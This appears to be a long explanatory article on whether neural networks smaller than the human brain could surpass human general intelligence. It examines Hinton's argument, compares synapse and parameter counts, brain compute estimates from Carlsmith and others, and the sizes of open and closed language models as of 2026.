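# Can artificial neural networks smaller than the human brain surpass human general intelligence?

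## What is claimed, and what does it mean for a network to be smaller than the brain?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of many simulated connections, loosely modelled on those between brain cells. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these networks. Even the largest have far fewer connections than a human brain, yet they can answer questions on more subjects than any one person could. Some researchers hold that a network smaller than the brain could surpass people in general intelligence, while others expect that the full range of human abilities will take a network at least as large as the brain.

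The best-known case for the smaller network comes from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. He told *60 Minutes* that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections and the human brain about 100 trillion (CBS News, *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks of advanced AI*, 2023). Yet a chatbot "knows far more than you do", he said, which suggested to him that it had "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

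### Neurons, synapses and parameters

Hinton explained how neurons work and learn in a WBUR radio interview, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025). A neuron is a brain cell that receives signals, a few from the senses and most from other neurons. If it receives enough input, it sends a pulse to other neurons. The pulse arrives at a junction called a synapse, where it injects some electric charge into the receiving cell. The amount of charge depends on the synapse's strength, and the brain learns by changing those strengths.

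An artificial network imitates this with arithmetic. Each simulated neuron, or unit, takes in some numbers, multiplies each by an adjustable number called a parameter (or weight), adds up the products and passes on a signal if the total is high enough. In *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, a podcast interview with Yascha Mounk, Hinton gives the example of a unit that detects a small vertical edge in a picture. The unit takes input from six pixels, three on the left and three on the right, and needs only six parameters, one for each pixel. The parameters are +1 for the left pixels and −1 for the right pixels, and a bright pixel counts as 1 and a dark one as 0. If the left side is bright and the right side dark, the total is 3 and the unit turns on. If both sides are bright, the total is 3 − 3 = 0 and it stays off.

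Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its input from the one below. In a network that recognises birds, the lowest layer might detect edges, the next might detect pairs of edges that meet like a beak or rings of edges that look like an eye, and a later one might detect a beak and an eye in the right positions for a head. Nobody sets these parameters by hand. Training starts with random values, shows the network a picture of a bird, and compares its answer (55% bird, say) with the right one. A procedure called backpropagation then works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each parameter would have improved the answer, and each parameter is nudged in the better direction. A language model learns in the same way, except that its task is to predict the next token, a piece of text about three quarters of a word long. The right answer is the token that comes next in the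 text, so no one has to label anything.

Hinton explained to WBUR's interviewer that such a system has trillions of connection strengths, not trillions of lines of code as she had assumed. He said the code that specifies how to learn is short.

Running a trained network is called inference. Inference does not change the network's stored parameters, which stay fixed until the developer trains a new version. OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?") stresses this point in arguing against Hinton. A chatbot can seem to learn from its users because the program keeps the text of the conversation and feeds it back in as input.

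### Hinton's argument, step by step

The whole case for a smaller network, from the count of connections to general intelligence, takes seven steps.

1. The largest chatbots of 2023 had about 10^12 (a trillion) parameters. This is an estimate of something countable; OpenAI did not publish the size of GPT-4, its leading model at the time.
2. A human brain has about 10^14 synapses. This is a measurement, though a rough one, and other estimates run to 10^15.
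3. One parameter is comparable to one synapse. This is an inference.
4. A chatbot knows far more than any one person. This is an observation, but without a scale.
5. So the chatbot holds more knowledge per connection, and must have a better way of learning. The first half follows from steps 1 to 4. The second half is an inference.
6. Knowing more is evidence of greater intelligence. This is an inference.
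7. The advantage will extend to every cognitive ability. This is an inference, and also a forecast.

If all seven hold, a network smaller than the brain can surpass human general intelligence. Hinton's remark on 60 Minutes covers only the first five.

Step 4 is hard to deny, but it is also hard to quantify. In May 2023 Hinton put GPT-4's knowledge at "hundreds of times more" than any single human's, according to Hamilton (2023), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter than humans*. At a conference the same month he put it at a thousand times, according to Sara Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. By 2025 the figure was thousands of times, in the abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*. None of these accounts includes a method of counting, so the multiplier probably means little more than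 "a lot". Taken literally, a thousand times the knowledge in a hundredth of the connections would be 100,000 times as much per connection. A ratio that extreme suggests that the two systems may be storing partly different things. Many of a brain's connections serve sight, balance and movement, which a test of general knowledge doesn't measure.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputes both steps 3 and 4 in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?* He writes that brains contain more than a thousand types of neuron and that it matters which types a synapse connects, whereas chatbots have nothing equivalent. He adds that what chatbots have is too patchy to compare with human knowledge. One had reported that Elon Musk died in a car crash, and another could name Tom Cruise's mother but could not work out who her son was. His point about neuron types shows that synapses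 and parameters can't be counted as equivalent. But if a synapse does more than a parameter, the chatbot is even smaller relative to the brain than Hinton's figures imply, which makes its abilities more surprising. The errors come from 2023 chatbots, and even allowing for them, those chatbots had far more knowledge than one person. The errors are a stronger objection to step 6, because someone who knows a fact can normally use it.

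Step 5 is weak because a learner can end up with more knowledge simply by reading more. Hinton's later restatements move towards this explanation. He told Mounk that the biggest language models have about a trillion connections and trillions of training examples, so training has to fit a lot of knowledge into relatively few connections. A person lives for about two billion seconds and has "connections to spare". On those figures, a brain has some 50,000 synapses for every second of its life. Such a brain is nowhere near full of facts, so the amount it knows is little evidence of how much each synapse could hold. The Bristol abstract adds that many copies of one network can study different parts of the data and then pool what they learned by averaging their parameters, which people cannot do. Both points help to explain why chatbots know so much, and neither requires backpropagation to be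 better than whatever learning rule the brain uses.

The basic comparison has barely changed since. Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a third-party summary of his Hobart lecture, reports him as saying that GPT-5 has about 1% as many connections as the brain and thousands of times a person's knowledge.

For Hinton, compression connects knowledge to intelligence, because a network that has to fit a great deal of knowledge into few connections does better to store what different subjects have in common. In his favourite illustration, from the same summary, he asked GPT-4 why a compost heap is like an atom bomb, and it answered that both are chain reactions, running at very different speeds and energies. One good analogy isn't enough to establish step 6, but it shows the kind of evidence needed, which is performance on problems where having read the answer doesn't help. Hinton was careful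 about step 7 in 2023. In remarks reported by Fortune (2023), he said GPT-4 was ahead of people in general knowledge but behind them in reasoning, and he expected the gap in reasoning to close because of the rate of progress. On 60 Minutes he said that in five years it "may well be able to reason better than us".

### Five ways to measure size

In Hinton's argument, "smaller" means having fewer connections. This is one of at least five possible measures of size, and a network can be smaller than a brain by one measure and larger by another. This section compares a network of a trillion parameters with the brain on all five, using round assumptions where necessary.

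Units are simulated neurons. According to Hamilton, the brain has roughly 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, or about 1,200 connections per neuron. An artificial network with a trillion parameters and 10,000 incoming connections per unit would have only 100 million units. The brain has about 860 times as many neurons.

Counted by connections, the network is 100 times smaller, or 1,000 times if the brain has 10^15 synapses.

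The number of bits stored is the number of connections multiplied by the bits each one holds. At 16 bits per parameter, a common format, the network takes up 1.6 × 10^13 bits, or two terabytes. If a synapse could take 16 distinguishable strengths, it would hold 4 bits, and the brain's 10^14 synapses would hold 4 × 10^14 bits. The brain would then have 25 times as many bits as the network, compared with 100 times as many connections. If a synapse could only be strong or weak (1 bit), the brain would have about 6 times as many bits.

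Operations per second measure how much work the connections do. A network that uses all its parameters for every token performs about one multiplication and one addition with each, so a trillion-parameter network performs about 2 × 10^12 operations per token. At 50 tokens a second, that makes 10^14 operations per second. If each of the brain's 10^14 synapses passes on one signal a second, and each signal counts as one operation, the brain performs the same number. A faster computer would put the network ahead without adding any parameters, because this measure of size depends on the hardware as much as on the network.

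The order reverses on the last measure, energy. Hinton concedes in Analytics India Magazine's *AI Likely to Outsmart Us Before We Decode the Brain, says Geoffrey Hinton* that biological computation needs very little energy, and that digital systems learn better but need significantly more power.

So the same network might have hundreds of times fewer units than a brain, 100 times fewer connections and somewhat fewer bits, but perform about as many operations and use more energy. These differences matter for the idea that better mathematics and faster hardware can substitute for size. A network that replaced missing connections with more operations per second would still count as smaller in Hinton's sense, but it would reduce one kind of size by increasing another.

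### One task, all tasks, or better than people at all tasks

People who say that a smaller network can rival the brain may mean any of three things, and the evidence for each is different.

The weakest version is that a smaller network can match a person at one task. That has been true for decades. Hinton told Mounk that networks of the 1980s and early 1990s, tiny by present standards, at one point read the amounts on about 10% of the cheques in North America. A stronger version is that one smaller network can match a person in general. The strongest, which is what Hinton's argument needs, is that it can surpass people in general. (Which people is a further choice: the average adult, or the best specialist in each field.)

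Success at single tasks does not by itself amount to general intelligence. A general network would have to be as big as all the specialized networks combined if every human skill needed its own parameters, but it could be much smaller if skills overlap heavily.

General intelligence here means the ability to learn and perform well across the whole range of cognitive tasks that people do, and each part of that definition affects the answer. Someone who cares mostly about breadth may think the matter is already settled. In Hg's *How will AI change the world?*, an investment firm's account of an event with Hinton, the AI researcher Tim Rocktäschel claims that systems have reached "emergent AGI" (artificial general intelligence) at the level of a "not very bright adult", with one-fiftieth of the brain's connectivity. Marcus sets a stricter standard, the ability to reason flexibly and reliably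 about unfamiliar situations, and by that standard he judged the chatbots of 2023 not intelligent at all. The definition also requires learning. A network whose parameters stay fixed after training can adapt only within the text it is given, and it is debatable whether that counts as learning a new job. Hinton's test for superintelligence, in the Stellar Moments summary, is that it would win a debate with you about anything, but a system could pass that test without being able to learn a trade.

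Someone can accept that chatbots know more than people do and still doubt that a network smaller than the brain will surpass human general intelligence. On this view, generality may require a network as large as the brain. A single skill needs few connections, as the cheque readers showed, and facts from text may need few too. But a person also sees, moves, plans, reads other people's intentions and copes with thousands of rare situations that hardly appear in writing, and much of that may need its own connections. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so natural selection would tend to remove any that did no work, and the survival of 100 trillion synapses is some evidence that people need them. The history of artificial networks also gives this view some support. Hinton told Mounk that the methods of the 1980s failed on real photographs mainly because they needed about a million times more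 data and computing power. He also expected networks to grow. He told TIME (2023) that digital intelligence might already be better than the brain and was "just not scaled up quite as big"; the magazine estimated that systems could reach 100 trillion connections in less than five years. If the missing abilities appear only as networks approach that number, the doubters will have been right about size, even though much smaller networks had long since surpassed people in general knowledge.

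## How large is the human brain, measured as a computer?

Neuroscientists know the number of neurons in the human brain to within about 10% and the number of synapses to within a factor of ten. But estimates of the computing power a machine would need to do what a brain does range from 10^12 to 10^43 operations per second, mainly because researchers disagree about how much of the brain's activity the machine would have to reproduce.

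### Counting the parts

The usual figure of 86 billion neurons comes from a 2009 study by Azevedo and colleagues, who found an average of 86.1 billion in adult men, give or take 8.1 billion, along with nearly as many cells of other kinds. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) combines that count with an estimate of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, for a total of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Synapses are hard to count because they are only 200 to 500 nanometres across, which requires an electron microscope, and because they start to decay shortly after death. Brain size also varies between people by as much as twofold, but this is small compared with the tenfold uncertainty in the number of synapses.

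Most of the neurons are not where most of the synapses are. In a blog post comparing brains with artificial networks, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers (2015) puts about three quarters of all neurons in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for its part in movement. Some 50 billion of these are granule cells, tiny neurons with about 15 incoming synapses each, which makes 0.75 trillion synapses. The cerebellum's 100 million Purkinje cells, at about 100,000 synapses each, add another 10 trillion. The cerebrum, which does most of what people would call thinking, has only a quarter of the neurons, but at 5,000 to 15,000 synapses each they have somewhere between 110 and 320 trillion. On these figures the cerebellum has three quarters of the brain's neurons and less than a tenth of its synapses. (Dettmers's own total for the whole brain, 10 trillion synapses,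 is ten times below the usual low estimate and doesn't fit his figures for single cells.)

Most of the brain's neurons are granule cells, so synapses are a better basis than neurons for comparing a brain with a network. The 100 trillion synapses in Hinton's argument are at the low end of the range of estimates.

### What a synapse can store

In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (2015), Bartol, Bromer and colleagues estimated how much information one synapse can hold by measuring the sizes of synapses. They used electron-microscope images to reconstruct a 6 × 6 × 5 micrometre block of rat hippocampus, a brain region involved in forming new memories. Many synapses there sit on a spine, a small bulb on the receiving neuron. A bigger spine head goes with a stronger synapse, so size can serve as a measure of strength.

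To find out how precisely the brain sets that size, Bartol and colleagues compared pairs of synapses that shared the same history. Such pairs occur naturally, though only occasionally, when one axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's outgoing signals, makes two contacts with the same dendrite, a branch that receives signals. Both synapses then get the same incoming pulses and belong to the same receiving cell. Across 17 such pairs, the two spine heads were nearly identical in volume, with a typical variation of about 8%. Synapses from one axon onto different dendrites had different histories and were no more alike than random pairs.

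The largest spine head was 60 times the size of the smallest. If an ideal observer must be able to tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time, each size must be about 17% larger than the last, and about 26 sizes cover the whole range. A choice among 26 sizes carries 4.7 bits, because 2^4.7 is about 26. A stricter threshold of 76% gives about 23 sizes and 4.5 bits.

At 4.7 bits each, 10^14 synapses hold 4.7 × 10^14 bits, or about 59 terabytes. 10^15 synapses would hold about 590 terabytes.

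That estimate extrapolates from 17 pairs of synapses in one region of the rat brain to the whole human brain. Bartol and colleagues present 26 synapse sizes as a minimum, so the true capacity per synapse could be higher. But they also calculate that synapses need time to reach this precision because they are unreliable. A computer can rewrite a parameter to full precision in one step, while a synapse that releases its chemical messenger only one time in ten needs about 1,300 pulses to average out the noise, or 22 minutes at one pulse per second.

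Other estimates are lower. Carlsmith lists evidence for 0.25 bits, about 1 bit, and 3 to 5 bits per synapse. At 0.25 bits, 10^14 synapses would hold only 3 terabytes, not much more than a trillion-parameter network. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Bartol and colleagues counted the synapse sizes that an observer with a microscope could tell apart. Theoretical models of memory measure how much a whole network of neurons can store and recall, and they give slightly under 1 bit per synapse.

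*Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* (2014) points out that the brain grows new synapses and that where a synapse grows is also information, which could make the figure higher. If a new synapse could attach to any of 1,000 neurons within reach (a number chosen only for illustration), its location would carry 10 bits, twice as much as its strength, and would raise the low estimate from 59 terabytes to 184. This is again an upper bound, because the brain might not be able to use all of that information.

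### Operations per second

Carlsmith's report estimates a different quantity, the amount of arithmetic a computer would have to perform to match the brain. Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to know when AI might match people. He measures arithmetic in FLOP/s, the number of FLOPs per second, where a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition. He considered four methods of estimating how many FLOP/s would be needed.

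| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | The signals that brain cells send one another | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional | Edge and motion detection in the retina | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Functional | Deep networks that predict the retina's output | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Functional | Image classifiers compared with the visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Limit | The brain's power supply of about 20 watts | At most about 7 × 10^21 |
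| Communication | How fast the brain moves information around | 10^14 or less in one version, 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 in another |

He gives most weight to the mechanistic method. What happens inside a brain cell can affect behaviour only through the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a program that reproduced those signals could ignore the rest of the cell's chemistry. The core of the estimate is synapses × pulses per synapse per second × FLOPs per pulse.

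- Low end: 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s
- High end: 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s

Carlsmith differs most from earlier authors on the firing rate, which many of them assumed was around 100 pulses a second. Some neurons can fire that fast, but the brain couldn't supply enough energy for all of them to do so. Lennie calculated in 2003, from the energy each pulse uses, that neurons in the cortex (the outer layer of the cerebrum) fire on average 0.16 times a second. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 would use more than the whole body. Recordings often show higher rates, but they may be biased towards the most active cells. Some of the experts Carlsmith spoke to used rates of up to 10 a second, which would raise the top of his range to 10^18.

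His low figure of one FLOP per pulse comes from the simplest account of a synapse, in which each arriving pulse just adds the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. The high figure of 100 allows for more complicated synapses. Sarpeshkar, for example, allotted 40 FLOPs to modeling how a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds.

The program also has to work out when each neuron fires. This computation may not be negligible, even though there are at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, because the program may have to update every neuron each millisecond, whereas a synapse needs no computation until a pulse arrives. Simple models take 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents through the cell's membrane, takes about a million, or 10^17 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons, which is again the top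 of Carlsmith's range.

Dendrites make the estimate harder because they do more than pass signals along. A branch can combine its inputs in ways that simple addition doesn't capture, and can produce pulses of its own. Carlsmith uses a toy example to show that the extra computation may be small. A neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and passes the total through one non-linear function, meaning one whose output isn't simply proportional to its input. At 1 FLOP per addition and 10 for the function, that takes 1,010 FLOPs. If the inputs are instead grouped into ten branches of 100, each with its own function, and the results are combined the same way, the total is 1,120 FLOPs. That is only 11% more, for a neuron that can do more interesting things. But the example assumes that the program processes every input at every time step. If synapses need no computation while they are idle but the branches need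 constant updating, a hundred branches per neuron could raise the total computation a hundredfold.

Learning is another weak point in the estimate, but Carlsmith thinks the computation it needs probably falls within the same range, partly because many of the brain changes involved are slow. He expects the brain's other forms of signalling, such as chemicals that spread through the tissue, to add little, since they are slower, less precise or less common than pulses through synapses.

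The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. One version uses EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier that needs about 10^9 FLOPs per picture. People can recognise about ten images a second, and at that speed the classifier needs 10^10 FLOP/s. In his middle case, Carlsmith assumes that the classifier does the work of 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, and that matching human recognition would take 100 times more computing. On those assumptions, matching the whole brain would take 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. He calls the inputs "very made-up".

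Two estimates of the computation done by the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, differ by a factor of at least 10,000. The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, and estimated that this takes 10^9 calculations a second. Deep networks that predict the retina's actual output pulses need roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. Moravec's estimate omits other functions of the retina, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changes in light, but the deep networks may well use far more arithmetic than the task requires. Carlsmith gives both estimates less weight than the mechanistic estimate, and scaling up from a retina to a brain adds another thousandfold uncertainty.

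Carlsmith's limit method uses the minimum energy needed to erase a bit to calculate a ceiling on the brain's computing power. The ceiling isn't strict, because the brain need not work by anything like FLOPs. The communication method is the least developed. AI Impacts, a research group, estimated the brain's signal traffic and multiplied it by the 500 to 600 FLOP/s that supercomputers have per unit of traffic. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, judged that the brain communicates no better than a V100, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 and could perform 10^14 FLOP/s. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least 100, and Carlsmith had not vetted either.

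In a shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he judges overall that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required at under 10%. These are personal degrees of confidence, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured low estimates.

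### Enough is not the same as necessary

Carlsmith was estimating how much computing power would be enough, and he says the minimum could be lower. He compares the problem to working out how many bricks it takes to bridge a river when only one bridge exists. Counting its bricks might show that 100,000 are enough, but not whether a better design could use half as many. Similarly, a sound estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s based on how the brain works would show that this much is enough, but not whether 10^13 FLOP/s would be.

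Carlsmith's range therefore doesn't rule out success by a smaller network, although such numbers are often treated as a threshold that machines must reach. Nor does it guarantee success, because a machine also needs software, and Carlsmith did not try to estimate how hard that would be to create. Christiano suggests a reason the brain's figures might still bear on the minimum. He expects that the brain performs at least some tasks nearly as efficiently as possible while using most of its resources. A machine with much less computing power than the brain would fail at those tasks. Carlsmith didn't investigate this claim.

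Carlsmith's estimate is also limited to the computation needed to match one typical brain on each task. Surpassing people in general would mean something closer to a single system that does physics as well as the best physicist and writes as well as the best novelist, which the estimate doesn't cover. It also leaves out the computation needed to train the system.

The number of FLOP/s also doesn't determine the number of parameters, since 10^15 FLOP/s could come from 10^15 parameters each used once a second or from 10^12 each used a thousand times a second. The synapse count is the one figure of Carlsmith's that is relevant to size in Hinton's sense.

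### The case for much higher numbers

Dettmers reached 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s, ten thousand times the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, and called it a lower bound. He argued that a single neuron works much like a small image-recognition network, because its dendrites filter their inputs before the cell body combines them. Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near*, sets out the multiplication:

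8.6 × 10^10 neurons × 200 time steps a second × (10,000 synapses × 5 recent time steps) × (5 × 50 dendritic branches × 5 recent time steps)

Byrnes objects to the terms in brackets. Multiplying synapses by branches counts a separate calculation for every pair, although most synapses aren't on the branch in question. A program could instead process each synapse once, add up the results for each branch, and pass on the totals. That takes 10,000 plus 250 calculations instead of Dettmers's 10,000 times 250, a reduction by a factor of nearly 250. The two fives for recent time steps make another factor of 25, which Byrnes thinks is mostly unnecessary, since a program can keep a running record of the neuron's state and update it. He divides by roughly another ten because most synapses are idle at any moment. Altogether, he finds the estimate about 50,000 times too high. He asks readers not to treat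 the reduced figure as his own estimate, and defers to Carlsmith for that. In a note added in December 2025, he wrote that he was more confident in this criticism than ever.

Dettmers's account of the neuron doesn't require every synapse to interact with every branch, so the objection holds. His other defence is that his figure leaves out proteins that carry signals inside the cell, genes that switch on and off with experience, and cells other than neurons. But many of these processes are slow. A change that takes minutes or hours needs far fewer updates than a pulse does, so including it need not raise the total much.

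Beniaguev and colleagues provide better evidence for a number that high. They trained deep networks to imitate a detailed computer model of one neuron from the cortex, predicting its voltage and pulses millisecond by millisecond from random inputs. The network in their 2020 preprint, the version Carlsmith describes, needed seven layers, and the 2021 journal article gives a range of five to eight. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, whose response to a signal is long-lasting and depends on the neuron's voltage. When the researchers removed the receptors' effect, a much smaller network with a single hidden layer (one between input and output) was enough.

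The seven-layer network performs about 10 million multiplications and as many additions for each millisecond of the neuron's activity, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Simulating 10^11 neurons this way would take 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The same arithmetic implies about 9 million parameters to imitate a cell with 1,278 synapses, or roughly 7,000 per synapse. If the brain really needed that many parameters per synapse, it would be equivalent to a network of nearly 10^18 parameters, and Hinton's comparison of one synapse with one parameter would be badly wrong. However, Beniaguev and colleagues expected that a smaller network could imitate the neuron, and they set a demanding standard of precision. Carlsmith calls the result suggestive but doesn't treat it as strong evidence.

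The highest estimates come from research on brain emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) defines an emulation as a model that produces the same outputs as a brain by the same internal causes, down to a chosen level of detail. The computation required depends almost entirely on that level. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates, which Carlsmith cites, range from 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of populations of neurons to 10^43 FLOP/s for a model of the random behaviour of single molecules. In an informal poll at a workshop on emulation, most attendees seemed to expect the necessary level of detail to require between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s. Zanichelli and colleagues still consider it unresolved which details to include. They add that memory and the speed of connections between processors now limit simulations of mammal-sized brains more than processing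 power does.

An emulation has to work the way a brain does, but general intelligence, as defined here, requires only that a system learn and perform as well as people do. Most of this range is therefore irrelevant unless general intelligence depends on the brain's fine details.

### Copying a neuron and doing its job

Predicting what a neuron will do can take much more computing than performing the neuron's function. Carlsmith makes the comparison with a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict, though that doesn't mean a hurricane can do everything a supercomputer can. The network that imitated a cortical neuron had to reproduce its voltage in detail, whether or not those details affect anything the brain does, and it had to do so using components quite unlike the neuron's own.

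A commenter on Byrnes's post reverses the exercise by considering how long a person would take to simulate a computer. Someone with pencil and paper needs several seconds for one multiplication, so it would take hundreds of trillions of people to keep up with a single V100 chip. That number mostly reflects how poorly suited people are to a computer's kind of work, not how much more intelligent the chip is. Some of the computation needed to simulate a neuron may likewise reflect how poorly suited computers are to a neuron's kind of work.

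Researchers know what a few small circuits do. About 30 neurons in the stomach of crabs and related animals produce the rhythms that drive its muscles. Fairly simple models reproduce those rhythms, and very different settings of the neurons and synapses give almost the same result. Carlsmith suspects that a program could generate the rhythm without modelling neurons at all. In locusts, a neuron that helps the animal avoid collisions seems to use the physics of its dendrites and cell body to take logarithms, multiply and add, all of which a computer can do directly. But detail that seems unnecessary in one test may matter in another. Eve Marder, an expert on the stomach circuit, told Carlsmith that some of its biological machinery smooths the transitions between rhythms, which most models fail to do.

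Nobody knows what most parts of the brain do, so it is hard to say what a program could leave out. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and a map of their connections has existed since 1986. Yet in 2020 no simulation behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations, though a lack of computing power did not seem to be the main obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models now reproduce some specific behaviours.

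Dettmers considers it arrogant to expect to match the brain with much less computing than the brain uses. Extending the argument from brain tissue's energy use, he reasons that evolution must have made brains as efficient as it could, and that researchers who don't yet understand how the brain learns can't expect to improve on it. But evolution was optimising cells, which had to grow from an embryo and live on the available food. The best design under those constraints needn't be the one that uses the fewest operations on a chip. Carlsmith counts such constraints among the reasons why the brain's tasks might take less than 10^13 FLOP/s.

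Beniaguev and colleagues proposed trying to teach a real cortical neuron a task that their seven-layer network can perform, such as classifying handwritten digits. The experiment would help settle how much a single neuron can do. Christiano is very sceptical that a neuron could learn such a task. If one did, Carlsmith would take that as very strong evidence that neurons can do more than simple models imply. It would also be much harder to justify counting a synapse as one parameter.

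## How large are today's networks by the same measures?

The largest network with a published size has 2.8 trillion parameters, or one for every 36 synapses in a human brain if the brain has 10^14 synapses. It uses only 104 billion of those parameters to process each token. The companies with the strongest models keep the sizes of those models secret, so a comparison with the brain must rely on open models, whose parameters anyone can download, and on indirect estimates of the size of closed ones.

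### The largest open models

The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a network with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. According to Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), it was the largest open model to date and came third in tests by the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis, behind two closed models. The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) lists 1 trillion parameters for Moonshot's flagship of a year earlier. Between those two releases, the Chinese company DeepSeek held the size record for open models with V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. The Decoder put the next largest at the time, a later version of Kimi K2, at 1.1 trillion.

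More networks of this size may follow. Alibaba has announced an open model with 2.4 trillion parameters (Guangming Online), and MiniMax reportedly plans one with 2.7 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *MiniMax plans China's biggest AI model, and will open-source it*). Two Western models released in October 2026 are smaller. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters (Mint, 2026, *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance*), and Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has 1.05 trillion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

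| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share used for each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 49 billion | 4.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 42 billion | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |

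### Sparse experts

Total and active parameters differ because these networks use a sparse design called a mixture of experts. In an ordinary network, every token passes through all the parameters of every layer. In a sparse network, most layers contain many separate blocks of parameters, called experts. In each of these layers, a small component called the router scores the layer's experts for each token and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores. The other experts are not used for that token but may be used for the next one.

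Kimi K3 shows how far this can go. According to the model card from Kimi, Moonshot's model brand, 92 of its 93 layers have experts. Each of those layers has 896 to choose from and uses 16 of them per token, plus 2 shared experts that process every token. The card also gives the experts' dimensions. If each expert consists of three grids of 3,584 × 3,072 parameters, as is usual for this type of layer, it has about 33 million parameters. The arithmetic then works out as follows:

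- All experts: 33 million × 896 × 92 = 2.7 trillion parameters
- Experts chosen for one token: 33 million × 16 × 92 = 49 billion parameters

So experts make up nearly the whole network, and each token uses one in 56 of them. The other 55 billion active parameters are in the parts that every token passes through.

Sparse experts let a developer add parameters, and with them room for knowledge, without adding much arithmetic per token. The fair comparison with the brain uses total parameters for connections and active parameters for computation, because the brain is sparse too. At the low firing rates that Lennie calculated, most synapses in the cortex carry no signal in any given second, yet they all count towards the 10^14.

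### Inferring the size of closed models

OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose how many parameters their leading models have, but the models' prices and speeds give some indication. To produce a token, a chip has to read the active parameters from memory and calculate with them, so a larger network takes more chip time per token and is slower or more expensive to run.

Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, used this to estimate the size of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model. Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, a group that collects data on AI development, started from GPT-4, which he took to have 1.8 trillion parameters (a figure OpenAI hasn't confirmed). OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4 and $10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also ran at 100 to 150 tokens a second, while GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper successor to GPT-4, ran at 55 at most. Using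 a model of running costs that assumed $3 an hour for each chip, Erdil calculated that a version of GPT-4 would have to be about an eighth of the size, or 200 billion parameters, to match GPT-4o's speed and price. He warned that this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slower, at about 60 tokens a second, and cost $15 per million output tokens. With very efficient serving, Anthropic might have broken even at that price on a network as large as GPT-4. But it probably charged well above cost, and the model barely slowed down on long inputs, so Erdil guessed that the model had 400 billion parameters.

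On these estimates the leading models shrank about tenfold in less than two years, after growing from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 and 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. Erdil attributed the reversal largely to demand. Once millions of people were using chatbots, it paid to train a smaller network for longer and save on running it. He expected growth to resume, with an 80% chance that most models of the next generation would be larger than GPT-4. The developers have not published the sizes that would settle whether he was right. (Another method estimates size from how many obscure facts a model can recall.)

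Price has become a less reliable guide to network size since then. Kimi (2026) launched K3 at $15 per million output tokens, the same price as Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, although K3 is seven times as large as Erdil's guess for Sonnet. Better chips, sparser networks and thinner profit margins could all help explain this.

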